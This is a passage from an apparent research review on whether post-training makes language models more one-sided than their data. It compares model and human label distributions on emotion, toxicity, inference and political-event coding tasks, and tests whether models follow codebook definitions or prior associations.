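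In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on survey questions to which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. The share of examples giving the first group's answer ranged from 0% to 100% across eleven training sets. On reworded versions of the training questions, every training method made the models more one-sided than the data. This was still true when the researchers scored the full answer distributions, so picking the most likely answer cannot explain it. The effect was weaker when the models reasoned before answering. On questions outside the training data, the models moved in the same direction but by less.

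This is the most direct evidence that an imbalance in training text can produce a larger imbalance in answers. But the researchers used a small post-training set that they designed, and the result may not carry over to trillions of words of pretraining data. The groups' majority answers also leave out disagreement within each group.

The same experiments suggest that early preferences can be hard to remove. A second round of supervised tuning on balanced data brought the models back to roughly equal agreement with both groups, but DPO on balanced data changed them little. This fits the formula, in which equal rewards leave the reference model's odds unchanged.

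Dierking and colleagues trained models on only one side of disagreements about cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. Early in training, the models chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those on topics left out of the training. With more training, they became worse at answering from the opposite side when told to. The design is deliberately extreme, whereas commercial post-training mixes many aims.

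However, supervised tuning can narrow or widen a model's output, depending on the model and the data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that a model's output can be more varied than its target as well as less varied, and that supervised tuning can correct either error.

### Base models and their post-trained versions

A few developers release their models at every stage of training, which lets researchers see when the spread shrinks. The table compares three such model families. Its first row gives the distance from a requested distribution, so higher is worse. The other rows give the variety of a model's written answers as a percentage of the base model's, so lower means less varied.

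| Model and source | Base | After supervised tuning | After preference training | After training on checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, requested splits (Jang and colleagues) | 0.236 | 0.321 | 0.411 | 0.442 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks (Karouzos and colleagues) | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks (Karouzos and colleagues) | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Tulu 3 70B, poems (Zhang and colleagues) | 100% | 46% | 24% | not reported |

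In all three families, a large part of the drop in output diversity happens before preference training, so typicality bias in preference data cannot be the only cause. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) links the size of this early drop to the training data. The Think model learned from the worked reasoning of two other models, while the Instruct model's examples came from a wider range of sources. Some of the drop was an improvement, because it removed wrong answers.

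The format of the prompt is a possible confounder. Post-trained models usually receive prompts inside a template that marks who is speaking. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that such templates narrow a model's output even at high temperatures. Jang and colleagues controlled for this by keeping the prompt fixed and gradually adding the weight changes from tuning to the base model. In OLMo-2, the distance from the requested split rose from 0.236 with none of the supervised-tuning update to 0.317 with all of it, and to 0.410 with 1.25 times the update. Further training without instruction tuning did not have this effect in Qwen2.5, where a version trained on trillions of extra tokens followed the requested splits slightly better than the original base model.

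Survey answers are closer to human judgement than poems or requested splits are. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 questions about the economy from an American opinion survey. It measured the distance between the models' answers and the public's on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). When the models answered as individual respondents, the distance was 0.25 to 0.27 for the base models and 0.37 to 0.46 for the post-trained ones. When asked for the public's percentages instead, two of the three post-trained models were more accurate than their base versions.

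The base models' advantage is less impressive because giving each of the four options 25% would have scored 0.271, about the same as they did. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025) reports a similar pattern for Llama-2-7B. The base model's distance from survey answers was 0.173, compared with 0.178 for an equal split across the options and 0.308 for the chat version. A base model can therefore come closer than a chat model to the answers of a divided public simply because it spreads its probability almost evenly.

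*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison, is open to the same doubt. It compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions on 20 datasets of human answers, including one of the annotation datasets with 100 labels per item. On a scale where giving every answer an equal share scores 0 and a perfect match scores 100, post-training raised scores by up to 40 points when people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8. Above that level, where the 6–4 tweet would fall, the base models did better. But vague answers score best on those questions. Hu and colleagues also read token probabilities from the base models but asked the post-trained ones for percentages, so the comparison mixes two methods.

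Post-training can also move a model towards one population and away from another. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) followed OLMo-2-7B through its training stages and found that its answers moved closer to human ones on the World Values Survey but further from them on two other surveys. Companies do not release the base versions of their strongest models, so all of these paired comparisons come from open-weight models.

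### The many-voices argument

The main theoretical objection to the convergence claim is that a corpus contains many voices, and that predicting text well requires a model to learn how they differ. Lisa Argyle and colleagues made the case for using this in *Out of One, Many* (2022), the origin of a method in which researchers prompt a model with the backgrounds of many different people and count its answers. In the earlier example, the probability that a reader calls the tweet offensive is:

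P(offensive) = w_A × P(offensive | A) + w_B × P(offensive | B)

In a corpus, each group's weight w depends on how much that group writes. A researcher can instead prompt the model as each group in turn and weight the answers by the groups' real shares of the population. With two groups of equal size, 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% gives the correct 60%. This corrects for some groups writing more than others, provided the model has learned how each group responds, but not for differences within a group between people who write and people who do not.

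There is some evidence that base models have learned this. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured how far apart six demographic groups were in the models' answers and in the survey. For the base models, the two sets of distances correlated at 0.61 to 0.75, which vague answers alone would not produce, although the differences were only about 70% of their real size. For the post-trained models, the correlations were lower (0.35 to 0.59) and the differences were roughly double their real size. Sharpening within each group could widen the differences in this way. Suppose 80% of group A and 40% of group B would say yes to a question, and the groups are equal in size. A model that always gives each group's most likely answer would put them at 100% and 0%, so the gap would grow from 40 points to 100. The overall share saying yes would be 50%, still close to the true 60%, but the answers would show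 no disagreement within either group.

Jang and colleagues found something similar when they gave GPT-4o the backgrounds of survey respondents. When they repeated a question 50 times for the same person, the model gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases. Asking it once to estimate what percentage of the public would give each answer reduced the distance from the real survey results from 0.46 to 0.22. So post-training seems to preserve much of what a model has learned about the spread of opinion, even when its individual answers no longer show it.

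Zhang and colleagues come closest to checking this against a corpus. They asked models to name an American state and compared the answers with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text. When asked for a single state, models kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked to list states with probabilities, its probabilities closely followed the RedPajama frequencies. However, RedPajama is only a stand-in for the model's actual training data. State names are also easy to count, whereas judgements of a particular tweet may hardly occur in any corpus, so a model would have to infer how each group would react from what its members wrote about other things.

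## What comparisons of human and model label distributions have found

Researchers usually find that models' soft labels match human votes poorly. This is partly because some models put nearly all their weight on one label when people are split, as the convergence claim predicts. Other models spread their answers too widely, or give the wrong label to texts on which every annotator agreed.

### GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

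Lee, An and Thorne (2023) made one of the first such comparisons in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, which studied natural language inference. In this task, people read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. People often disagree about the answer, even though the question sounds less subjective than one about offensiveness. Much of the data came from ChaosNLI, the dataset with 100 labels per item described earlier.

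The clearest case of narrowing came from text-davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3. The entropy of its soft labels was below 0.1 on most items. Human entropy was mostly between 0.8 and 1.0 on two of the three parts of ChaosNLI and between 0.4 and 0.6 on the third. The model also fitted the human votes worst where people disagreed most. Its distance from them was 0.25 to 0.37 on the full datasets and 0.44 on the 100 most contested items. (These are square roots of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so they are not comparable with the figures for emotion labels below.)

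The same data give some support to the majority-label account. When Lee and colleagues replaced each item's original label with the majority of the 100 new votes, text-davinci-003's accuracy rose by 2 to 9 percentage points, depending on the part of the dataset. But in the two parts with three labels, it gave the majority label on only about 63% of items, so its confident answer was often one that most people had rejected.

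Stable Vicuna, a much weaker model, had the closest match on the most contested items, at 0.19. Its accuracy on one part of ChaosNLI was 34%, about the same as guessing. Its soft labels were vague on most items, and vague labels happen to fit items people disagree on.

Pavlovic and Poesio told GPT-3.5 to act as an expert annotator "who considers multiple worldviews and cultural nuances" and asked it for the probability of each label in the four datasets of offensive, abusive or sexist language described earlier. Its estimates clustered at 80–20 and 20–80. On average, they had higher entropy than the human votes, so they overstated the spread of views rather than narrowing it.

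This happened because annotators were unanimous on many of the texts. An 80–20 estimate has an entropy of 0.72, which is too high for a text with five identical votes (entropy 0) and too low for one that splits 3–2 (entropy 0.97). GPT-3.5 seems to have given one standard estimate for texts that were probably offensive and another for texts that probably were not, and to have varied them little according to how much each text would divide people.

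The model's errors were also one-sided. When Pavlovic and Poesio converted the estimates into single labels, 91% to 100% of the mistakes were false alarms, where the model called a text offensive, abusive or sexist but most annotators did not. With an Arabic prompt, it labelled every text in the Arabic dataset as sexist. A model that followed the majority would not err so consistently in one direction. This tendency could come from associations with offensive words, from safety training or from the views of an unusually sensitive group. It may also arise partly because a dataset of mostly harmless texts gives a model more chances for false alarms than for misses.

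### Emotion labels for Reddit comments

Inoshita and colleagues gave four newer models 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, which has 28 categories of emotion, and 2,000 sentences from EmoBank, where people had rated emotion on numerical scales. Each model answered 40 times per text across all temperatures, for a total of 640,000 answers. The results below pool each model's 40 answers per text.

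The table shows the results for the Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people. The entropy correlation measures whether a model's answers are most divided on the comments that most divide people. RoBERTa is a small classifier trained on human labels from the same collection.

| Model | Divergence, all comments | Divergence, unanimous comments | Divergence, no two annotators agreed | Entropy correlation | Emotions named per comment |
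|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.448 | 0.654 | 0.228 | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.537 | 0.644 | 0.204 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.561 | 0.630 | 0.219 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.314 | 0.567 | 0.235 | 1.1 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.299 | 0.10 | not reported | 0.471 | not reported |

All four language models were much further from the human votes than RoBERTa was, and their entropy correlations were about half as high. Their divergence was largest on the comments that divided people most, but it was also large on unanimous comments, where the four averages ranged from 0.31 to 0.56. A model that gave the majority label would have a divergence of 0 on unanimous comments, so the majority-label account fits these results badly.

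One likely reason is that the models named too many emotions. The prompt told them to select every emotion that applied. The figures in the last column can be calculated from the differences that Inoshita and colleagues report for each category, because they scaled the human shares to add up to 1 for each comment, while the models' rates add up to more. If a model names the right emotion on every run but always adds the same second one, its soft label is 50–50, which gives a divergence of 0.31 on a unanimous comment. The four models rank in the same order by divergence on unanimous comments as by number of emotions named.

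The entropy correlation has a similar weakness. Ten runs at temperature 0 should give almost identical answers, so a soft label's entropy at that setting can come mainly from each answer listing several emotions. GPT-5.4-mini's correlation was already 0.216 at temperature 0. The measure partly reflects whether a model lists more emotions for comments that people disagree about, and a model may list two emotions because it has high confidence that the writer feels both.

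The high divergences are therefore good evidence of a mismatch between human and model labels, but weak evidence of narrowing. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B all chose "disapproval" 16 to 27 percentage points more often than people did. Qwen3-8B overused it by only 2 points but chose "neutral" 16 points too often, while GPT-5.4-mini and Llama chose "neutral" 12 to 14 points too rarely. If all four models were expressing one corpus-typical judgement, we would expect their errors to be in the same direction.

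Qwen3-8B had low divergence, but its entropy correlation was barely higher than the others', so the low divergence does not mean that it reflected human disagreement better. In EmoBank, where the models rated from 1 to 5 how pleasant, excited and dominant each sentence made a reader feel, Qwen3-8B had the smallest average error of the four models but low correlations with human ratings. Its ratings varied only about half as much from sentence to sentence as people's did (standard deviations of 0.24 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 to 0.68). It avoided large errors by staying near the middle of the scale. This is a kind of convergence across texts, and it does not show whether the model missed disagreement among the people rating a single sentence.

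### Sampling, annotator numbers and model size

The sample of Reddit comments is deliberately unrepresentative. Annotators agreed unanimously on a quarter of the 2,000 comments, and no two shared a label on another quarter, compared with 13.6% and 6.3% of the full collection. This hardly affects the divergences, which range from 0.45 to 0.58 instead of 0.45 to 0.59 when the three levels of agreement are weighted by their frequencies in the full collection. The sampling may have raised the entropy correlations, because including more extreme cases usually does. On an ordinary sample of comments, they might be even lower than 0.20 to 0.24.

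Having three to five annotators per comment also affects the correlations more than the divergences. Kohli trained classifiers on random subsets of ChaosNLI's 100 votes per item. With ten votes per item, the classifiers achieved 87% to 95% of the possible improvement in matching the human label shares, but they needed 20 to 50 votes per item to learn which items were most divisive.

As described earlier, the limit on entropy correlations with three annotators per item was 0.44. If the same limit held for emotion labels, RoBERTa's 0.47 would be close to the best possible score, and the language models would have captured about half of what can be learned from the votes. This is only a rough guide, because the limit may well differ with 28 categories instead of three.

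Noise in the votes cannot explain the whole gap, since RoBERTa was scored against the same noisy votes and did much better. But the comparison favours RoBERTa, because it had learned this group's habits, such as when to choose "neutral", while the language models received only a list of category names. Inoshita and colleagues also do not mention excluding RoBERTa's training texts from their sample, so it may have been trained on some of the comments. A person who had never seen the dataset would be a fairer comparison, and might also disagree with the annotators about where annoyance ends and disapproval begins.

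The models in this study are small too. Two have 8 billion parameters, and the other two are cheaper versions of commercial models. Results from larger models in the study by Ni and colleagues, discussed below, suggest that size helps in some tasks but not others.

### Emotions with explicit wording

The models followed human votes much better for some emotions than for others. For each emotion, Inoshita and colleagues correlated the human and model shares across the comments. Depending on the model, the correlation was 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude and 0.51 to 0.66 for love, but only 0.10 to 0.15 for approval and 0.06 to 0.18 for realization. People often express gratitude with words such as "thank", while recognising approval or realization usually requires working out what the writer means.

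To test whether wording explains the difference, Inoshita and colleagues gave each category a lexical transparency score. It has two parts, both based on the comments to which people had given that label:

- **Similarity to the label's name.** A program converts the name, and each comment, into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. The first part is the cosine similarity between the name's embedding and the average embedding of the comments.
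- **Lexicon coverage.** The second part is the share of those comments that contain at least one word listed for that emotion in the NRC Emotion Lexicon, a published list of words and the emotions people associate with them.

Each part is then rescaled so that the lowest category scores 0 and the highest scores 1. If sₖ is the similarity for category k and cₖ is its coverage, the score is their average after rescaling:

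Tₖ = ½ × (sₖ − s_min)/(s_max − s_min) + ½ × (cₖ − c_min)/(c_max − c_min)

Across the 28 categories, this score had a rank correlation of 0.51 with how closely the models' labels tracked the human votes. With so few categories, that estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval roughly 0.17 to 0.74). Excluding two rare categories lowered the rank correlation slightly, to 0.47. The five most transparent emotions (love, gratitude, remorse, joy and sadness) averaged a human–model correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.19 for the five least transparent categories.

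Of the soft-label results discussed here, this result comes closest to linking a model's labels to surface features of text. If the corpus-typical account is right, a model should do best where certain words and a label usually go together. The score measures something like this association from the comments and category names, without using the four models' answers. The embedding program also learned from text, so its similarities partly reflect which words people often use together.

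But the score does not measure any of the four models' training data. Nobody counted how often "thank" appears near "gratitude" in that data, or compared models trained on different amounts of it. Lexicon coverage, the part of the score that counts words, correlated more weakly with human–model agreement (0.28) than similarity to the label's name did (0.42), and its correlation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15).

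The other accounts can explain the pattern too, since a careful reader would find gratitude easier to recognise than realization. If people label gratitude more consistently, the votes for it contain less noise, and any competent model would appear to follow them more closely. A better test would compare each category's human–model correlation with how well one annotator's labels predict another's. If models still did worse on the less transparent emotions after adjusting for annotator agreement, reliance on wording would be a more convincing explanation.

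Inoshita and colleagues report a similar gradient in EmoBank. The models' ratings of pleasantness correlated with human ratings at 0.49 to 0.67, compared with 0.19 to 0.34 for excitement and dominance. They argue that pleasantness shows most clearly in the words. But they did not calculate a transparency score for these scales, so this is only loose support.

For gratitude, the emotion usually associated with a comment's wording mostly matches the label people give it. A better test would use comments where the two differ, such as a sarcastic "thanks a lot" that most people read as annoyance.

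### Reasoning and estimates of the split

Ni and colleagues tested what helps models predict disagreement on five tasks, each with two possible answers. One task asked whether a post on the social network Gab was hateful, three asked whether a Reddit comment expressed a particular kind of emotion (positive, negative or ambiguous), and one asked which of two chatbot replies was better. They tested 60 setups, combining five model sizes from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, three kinds of reasoning, two ways of obtaining a soft label, and prompts with or without five examples.

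In 120 matched comparisons, asking the model for the share of annotators who would choose each label (a verbalised distribution) came closer to the human votes than sampling labels did 92.5% of the time on randomly chosen texts and 98.3% of the time on contested ones. Sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label. This result is partly due to the sampling prompt, which asked only for the most likely label.

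The three kinds of reasoning were a chat model answering immediately, the same model told to think step by step, and a reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 series. The largest model in that series was trained on problems with checkable answers. The table averages the results for verbalised distributions over the five tasks and all model sizes, using prompts without examples. The first two columns give the average gap between the estimated and actual shares. The last column gives the correlation between the estimated and actual variances, which measures how well the estimates reflect which texts people disagree about.

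| Model | Gap, random texts | Gap, contested texts | Correlation of variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, immediate answer | 0.254 | 0.260 | 0.224 |
| Chat model, step by step | 0.235 | 0.211 | 0.235 |
| Reasoning model | 0.228 | 0.246 | 0.240 |
| Small classifier fine-tuned on human votes | 0.195 | 0.156 | 0.288 |

Ni and colleagues conclude that training on checkable answers makes models worse at predicting human labels when people disagree strongly. Reasoning models, which are trained this way, did better than chat models in only 18% of comparisons on contested texts. Step-by-step thinking improved chat models' predictions in 70% of comparisons on the same texts. Forcing the reasoning models to think for longer rarely made a significant difference.

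The averages suggest only that the reasoning models may differ from the chat models mainly in confidence, and little in how well they identify contested texts. When given no examples, the reasoning models did worse on contested texts than chat models that worked step by step, but slightly better than chat models that answered at once. On random texts, they came closest of the three to the human votes and were about as good as the others at predicting which texts would divide people. More extreme estimates would produce this pattern, because they improve accuracy when people mostly agree but reduce it when people are divided.

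It is also hard to attribute the difference to training on checkable answers alone. Four of the five reasoning models are smaller models that learned to imitate the output of DeepSeek-R1, so they received that training only indirectly.

Another problem with the results on contested texts is that a model can score well on them without knowing which texts divide people. Ni and colleagues chose texts on which a third to a half of the annotators were in the minority. Always answering "50%" on such texts would miss the true share by at most 0.167, which is less than any of the language models' averages in the table. For the chatbot replies, the small classifier had the lowest average gap on contested texts, 0.094, even though its correlation of variances was 0.003, which means it had learned almost nothing about which replies would divide people.

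A high correlation is harder to achieve with vague answers. Correlations for the chat models thinking step by step averaged 0.36 on hate speech and 0.33 on negative emotions, but only 0.12 on ambiguous emotions. Models can therefore partly predict which texts will divide people, though how well depends on the task. The true relationship is probably somewhat stronger, since these correlations rest on few votes per text; Ni and colleagues required only at least four.

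The models' reasoning offers a possible explanation. Ni and colleagues examined it for a small sample of 40 texts on which the largest chat model and the largest reasoning model gave different estimates. In 85% of cases, the reasoning model's text focused on the annotation guidelines, as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while the chat model's text discussed how people from different backgrounds might react. The first approach resembles careful reading and might produce defensible labels, but it is a poor way to predict how a varied group will label a text.

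Larger models were generally better at predicting disagreement, but size improved prediction of the majority label more consistently. Performance rose with size in 87% of setups for the majority label, 73% for the correlation of variances and 57% for the match on contested texts. On negative emotions, larger models tended to be worse at identifying divisive comments. The small models' weak results in the emotion study may understate what larger models can do, but size alone does not reliably make models good at predicting human disagreement.

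The five examples had mixed effects too. They helped with hate speech and made the estimates worse for chatbot replies.

### Pools of models and texts with many votes

In *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026) treated each model answer as if it came from a participant in an annotation study, rather than asking one model for a spread of labels. They gave models the exact instructions that human annotators had received for natural language inference. They varied the answers by changing the sampling settings, using different sizes of the same model, or pooling answers from different models.

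Pools of models could produce label distributions similar to human ones, but they also made unusual judgements and had their own patterns of disagreement. To see how both can be true, suppose people split 60–40 on items 1 to 50 and agree on items 51 to 100, while a pool of models does the reverse. The overall amount of disagreement would be the same, but the models' disagreement would not show which items divide people.

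Kulmizev and colleagues also asked for explanations. The models' explanations were longer than people's but much less varied in style. This suggests some uniformity in how models write, but it is weaker evidence of uniformity in their judgements, because two explanations in the same style can give different reasons.

Li and colleagues provide the best check on whether poor matches result from having too few annotators. In addition to ChaosNLI, they tested 32 models on 1,000 online comments, each with at least 50 human votes on whether it was toxic. That many votes gives accurate human shares, but the pooled models still matched them poorly, estimating them about as well as 1.5 randomly chosen human votes would.

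Li and colleagues grouped comments by the share of people who called them toxic and chose equal numbers from each fifth of the range. If those shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one random vote has an expected squared error of 1/3, and a judge who always gave the majority label would have an error of 1/6. That judge would be worth two random votes, more than all 32 models together, so leaving out the minority view does not account for all of the models' error on toxicity.

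The majority-label account does better on natural language inference. Li and colleagues measured how concentrated each model's errors were along one direction, such as choosing "follows" over "contradicts". Most models' errors were more concentrated than those of random human votes would be. A hypothetical judge who always gave the majority label would show 77% of the models' average excess concentration on one task and 99% on another. A constant lean towards one label accounted for at most 11% of the model pool's squared error, so most of the error varied from item to item.

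Using only a few annotators can still distort the details of such comparisons. Li and colleagues also calculated how varied the models' errors were, expressed as a number of independent human votes. On one inference task, the result was 4.24 when they used all 100 human votes as the reference, but 3.35 when they used only five. The models' answers were the same in both calculations, but with five votes, random error in each label's share of the human votes made the models look more alike.

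Nakamura and colleagues report the most favourable evidence for models. In their political science tasks, most of the disagreement between models and individual coders fell on texts that also divided the coders. Some of this is unavoidable, because no single label can agree with all three coders when they split 2–1. But a model can also disagree with people on texts where people agree with each other, as the models for emotion labelling often did.

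The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Nakamura and colleagues asked for a choice between two answers and supplied a codebook, while Inoshita and colleagues offered 28 categories without definitions. These results alone cannot show whether the definitions or the simpler choice made the models' labels more like people's.

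## Experiments on whether labels follow instructions or prior associations

If a model's labels come from associations it learned in training, rewriting the instructions should barely change them. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) includes two moderation prompts that illustrate this test. Under one policy, a platform removes posts only if they explicitly dehumanise people for characteristics such as race or religion. Under the other, it removes anything containing slurs or derogatory language, regardless of intent. A careful annotator would keep the Covid tweet, which contains the word "bitch", under the first policy and probably remove it under the second. A model that relied mainly on the word's association with offensiveness would remove it under both.

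Tests like this measure the strength of a model prior, the label a model tends to give before it sees a task's definitions or labelled examples. They can't show where the prior came from, because pretraining and post-training both shape it. Most also score single labels, so they provide evidence about which judgement a model settles on, but little evidence about how much it narrows the spread of views.

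### One word, several codebooks

Political scientists define even a plain word like "protest" in incompatible ways. Halterman and Keith (2024) point out in *Codebook LLMs* that the Crowd Counting Consortium, which tracks protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or cause, while CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, excludes them from its protest category.

Codebooks also differ on whether a protest can include violence. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four codebooks using the sentence "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses". The Consortium's definition allows for violence by protesters, but that of ACLED, a conflict database, explicitly rules it out. A model that gave the sentence the same label under both codebooks would be wrong under one of them. Human annotators tend to notice gaps in a definition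 and ask whether, say, strikes count, while a model will usually return a plausible label without asking.

Halterman and Keith designed seven tests of whether models use the definitions they receive, and ran them on models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using a codebook for political violence in Pakistan. In three very easy tests, the model has to answer with a permitted label, match definitions copied word for word from the codebook to the right category, and do the same with copied examples. Another test changes the order of the categories, which should not affect the model's answers.

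The remaining three tests are harder:

- **An arbitrary exclusion.** The researchers add a rule that a category does not apply if the document mentions an elephant, and add a sentence about elephants to the document. The model should reject the category only when both additions are present.
- **Meaningless names.** They replace each category name with a placeholder such as "LABEL_1", so that only the definition shows what the category means.
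- **Swapped names.** They attach each definition to the name of a different category.

Three of the four models did well on the easy tests, but all four changed some labels when the order of the categories changed. The two models given the harder tests, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, did poorly on the elephant rule, and their scores fell when the tests used placeholders or swapped names. In one comparison, removing the definitions and leaving only the category names improved Mistral-7B's score.

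Some mistakes look like word association. Mistral-7B labelled one news report a "rally", it seems because the word appeared in the first sentence, although the event fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration. It also labelled a manifesto sentence about education funding as welfare, although the entry for that category excludes education. These errors are consistent with Inoshita and colleagues' finding that models match human votes best on emotions that people express in explicit words. Word association does not explain failing the elephant test, since no corpus links elephants to political violence. That failure shows that a small model can overlook a rule even when no prior association conflicts with it.

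### Definitions under the wrong names

Mishra and colleagues ran a much larger version of the swapped-name test on three datasets that Halterman and Keith had prepared, which cover American protests, political violence in Pakistan and sentences from party manifestos. In each codebook, they moved every definition to a different category name. If the definition of a riot appears under "assassination", for example, a model should label riots "assassination" if it follows the codebook and "riot" if it relies on the names.

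Mistral-7B labelled 1,000 documents per dataset under each of ten rearrangements. Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, labelled 200 under a single rearrangement, so its figures are less precise.

| Dataset and model | Follows the new definition | Keeps the original label | Gives some other label | Invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests, Mistral-7B | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| Political violence, Mistral-7B | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
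| Manifestos, Mistral-7B | 3.2% | 30.2% | 57.9% | 8.6% |
| Protests, Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5% | 57.0% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Political violence, Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5% | 45.0% | 30.5% | 0% |
| Manifestos, Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 49.5% | 50.5% | 0% |

On every dataset, both models kept the original label more often than they followed the new definition. With 8, 12 and 49 categories, picking a name at random would match the new definition 12.5%, 8.3% and 2.0% of the time. Mistral-7B's match rates were close to these, so it hardly followed the new definitions.

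But the new definitions did affect its labels. On the violence reports, Mistral-7B had an F1 score of 0.44 with only the category names and 0.55 with the normal codebook. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly assigned labels. With the definitions rearranged, the model gave the original label only 21% of the time. If it had ignored the definitions, it should have done about as well as it did with the names alone. F1 and simple agreement are not quite the same measure, but the drop is too large for that to explain it. On two of the three datasets, the model mostly gave a label that fitted neither the old codebook nor the new one, which looks more like confusion than a firm prior judgement.

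The prompts may partly explain why models kept the original labels. In Halterman and Keith's codebook, the entry for riots begins "A riot is a violent clash", and Mishra and colleagues changed only the label above each entry, so under the label "assassination" the entry would still have described a riot by name. A person given this codebook might well suspect a printing error and go by the usual meanings of the labels. GPT-4 reacted similarly in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, where Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) gave it false definitions for an inference task, such as one that described a contradiction as a statement that must be true. GPT-4 detected the conflict and declined to answer. Keeping the original label under a contradictory codebook is therefore weaker evidence of a rigid prior than it first seems.

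### Training and examples

Fine-tuning on human labels strengthened the original mapping. Mishra and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset's normal labels and repeated the test. Agreement with the original labels rose in all six cases, by 5 to 29 percentage points. Agreement with the new definitions fell for both models on the protest data, and rose clearly only for Llama on the manifestos, by 2 points. This is expected because the training data always paired the texts with their original labels. It matters for anyone who fine-tunes a model and later revises the codebook, because the model will be more accurate on the old labels but will keep applying the old categories.

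Labelled examples in the prompt had a much stronger effect than definitions. For each new text, the prompt included the 8 to 20 most similar training texts with their labels. When every definition had been moved to a different label but the examples kept their old labels, Mistral-7B's F1 score against the new mapping was between 0.02 and 0.03. It rose to between 0.49 and 0.70 when the examples' labels matched the moved definitions. The model then readily labelled riots as "assassination", which it had seemed unable to do before.

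The model may not have understood the new scheme, though. On the violence and manifesto data, a simple rule that copies the most common label among the retrieved examples, without a language model, achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that Mistral-7B gained from examples. The model could have been doing much the same thing. Even so, the result counts against a strict version of the convergence claim, in which a category name's associations determine the label whatever the prompt contains.

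### Richer codebooks and the order of their entries

Definitions also help when they don't contradict the category names. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classify what one political actor did to another. The codebook depends on fine distinctions. If an activist announces a hunger strike, the correct label is "threaten". Carrying out the strike is "protest", and ending it after negotiations is "yield". Anyone who relied on the words "hunger strike" would give all three the same label.

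Given only the names of the 15 categories, the models had an average F1 score of 0.46. Short definitions raised it to 0.57, and adding worked examples and rules for borderline cases raised it to 0.63. Nakamura and colleagues likewise found that a clearer codebook increased agreement between people and capable models. A model that labelled purely by association with the category names would not have improved like this.

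Reversing the order of the entries in the richest codebook changed 21.2% of the labels on a subset of 312 texts, even though the definitions stayed the same. Accuracy barely changed, from 0.619 to 0.625, so accuracy scores alone would not have revealed the problem. The label changes show a failure to apply the codebook consistently, but they aren't evidence that labels converge on corpus-typical judgements, because the order of the entries would not matter if a fixed association decided each label.

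He and colleagues also repeated the tests with placeholders and swapped names. With short definitions, the models' accuracy was 0.57 using placeholders and 0.61 using the real names. With labelled examples but no full definitions, it was only 0.15 using placeholders. With swapped names, accuracy ranged from 0.06 to 0.19 across all the prompting methods, and the richer codebook did no better than the short one.

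The results suggest that the models can use a definition when the category name means nothing, but not when the name already means something else. However, He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove every mention of the old names from the instructions and definitions. The swapped prompts also kept the original sample answers. The low scores could therefore reflect conflicting instructions as much as the names' familiar meanings.

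### Random examples and the pull of the prior

A more basic limitation of the codebook studies above is that they involve little room for legitimate human disagreement. Whether a report describes a riot or an assassination usually has one right answer once the codebook is complete, and Halterman and Keith's 2025 paper explicitly excludes subjective tasks. Emotion labelling is closer to the kind of judgement on which people differ.

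In *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) first estimated a model's prior associations between posts and emotions. They showed it several posts with emotion labels drawn at random from the dataset. The model could learn from these examples what sort of text to expect and how to format an answer, but not which posts should get which emotions, so the labels it gave to new posts served as an estimate of its prior. The researchers then replaced the random labels with the real ones and checked whether the model's answers moved towards the human labels or stayed close to the prior.

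The larger models' answers mostly stayed close to the prior. GPT-3.5's answers were more like the ones it gave when shown random examples than like the human labels, and real examples gave it essentially no advantage over random ones. The tendency to stay close to the prior was stronger in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than in the 13-billion version. Adding more examples, up to 25 in the main experiments, did not generally weaken this tendency.

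GPT-3.5's score nearly doubled when the researchers labelled the examples with its own prior answers and scored it against those, so the format of the task was not the obstacle.

This result is partly expected, because two sets of answers from one model share all of that model's habits, whereas human labels include errors and individual annotators' tastes. But the human labels were not just noise, since a small classifier trained on them did far better than any language model, by more than 50% on the Reddit comments.

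The prior was also less stable than the convergence claim implies. The same model's answers varied noticeably with different sets of random examples, about as much as they did with different sets of real examples. So the models' answers stayed near their priors, but a model did not always give the same post the same answer.

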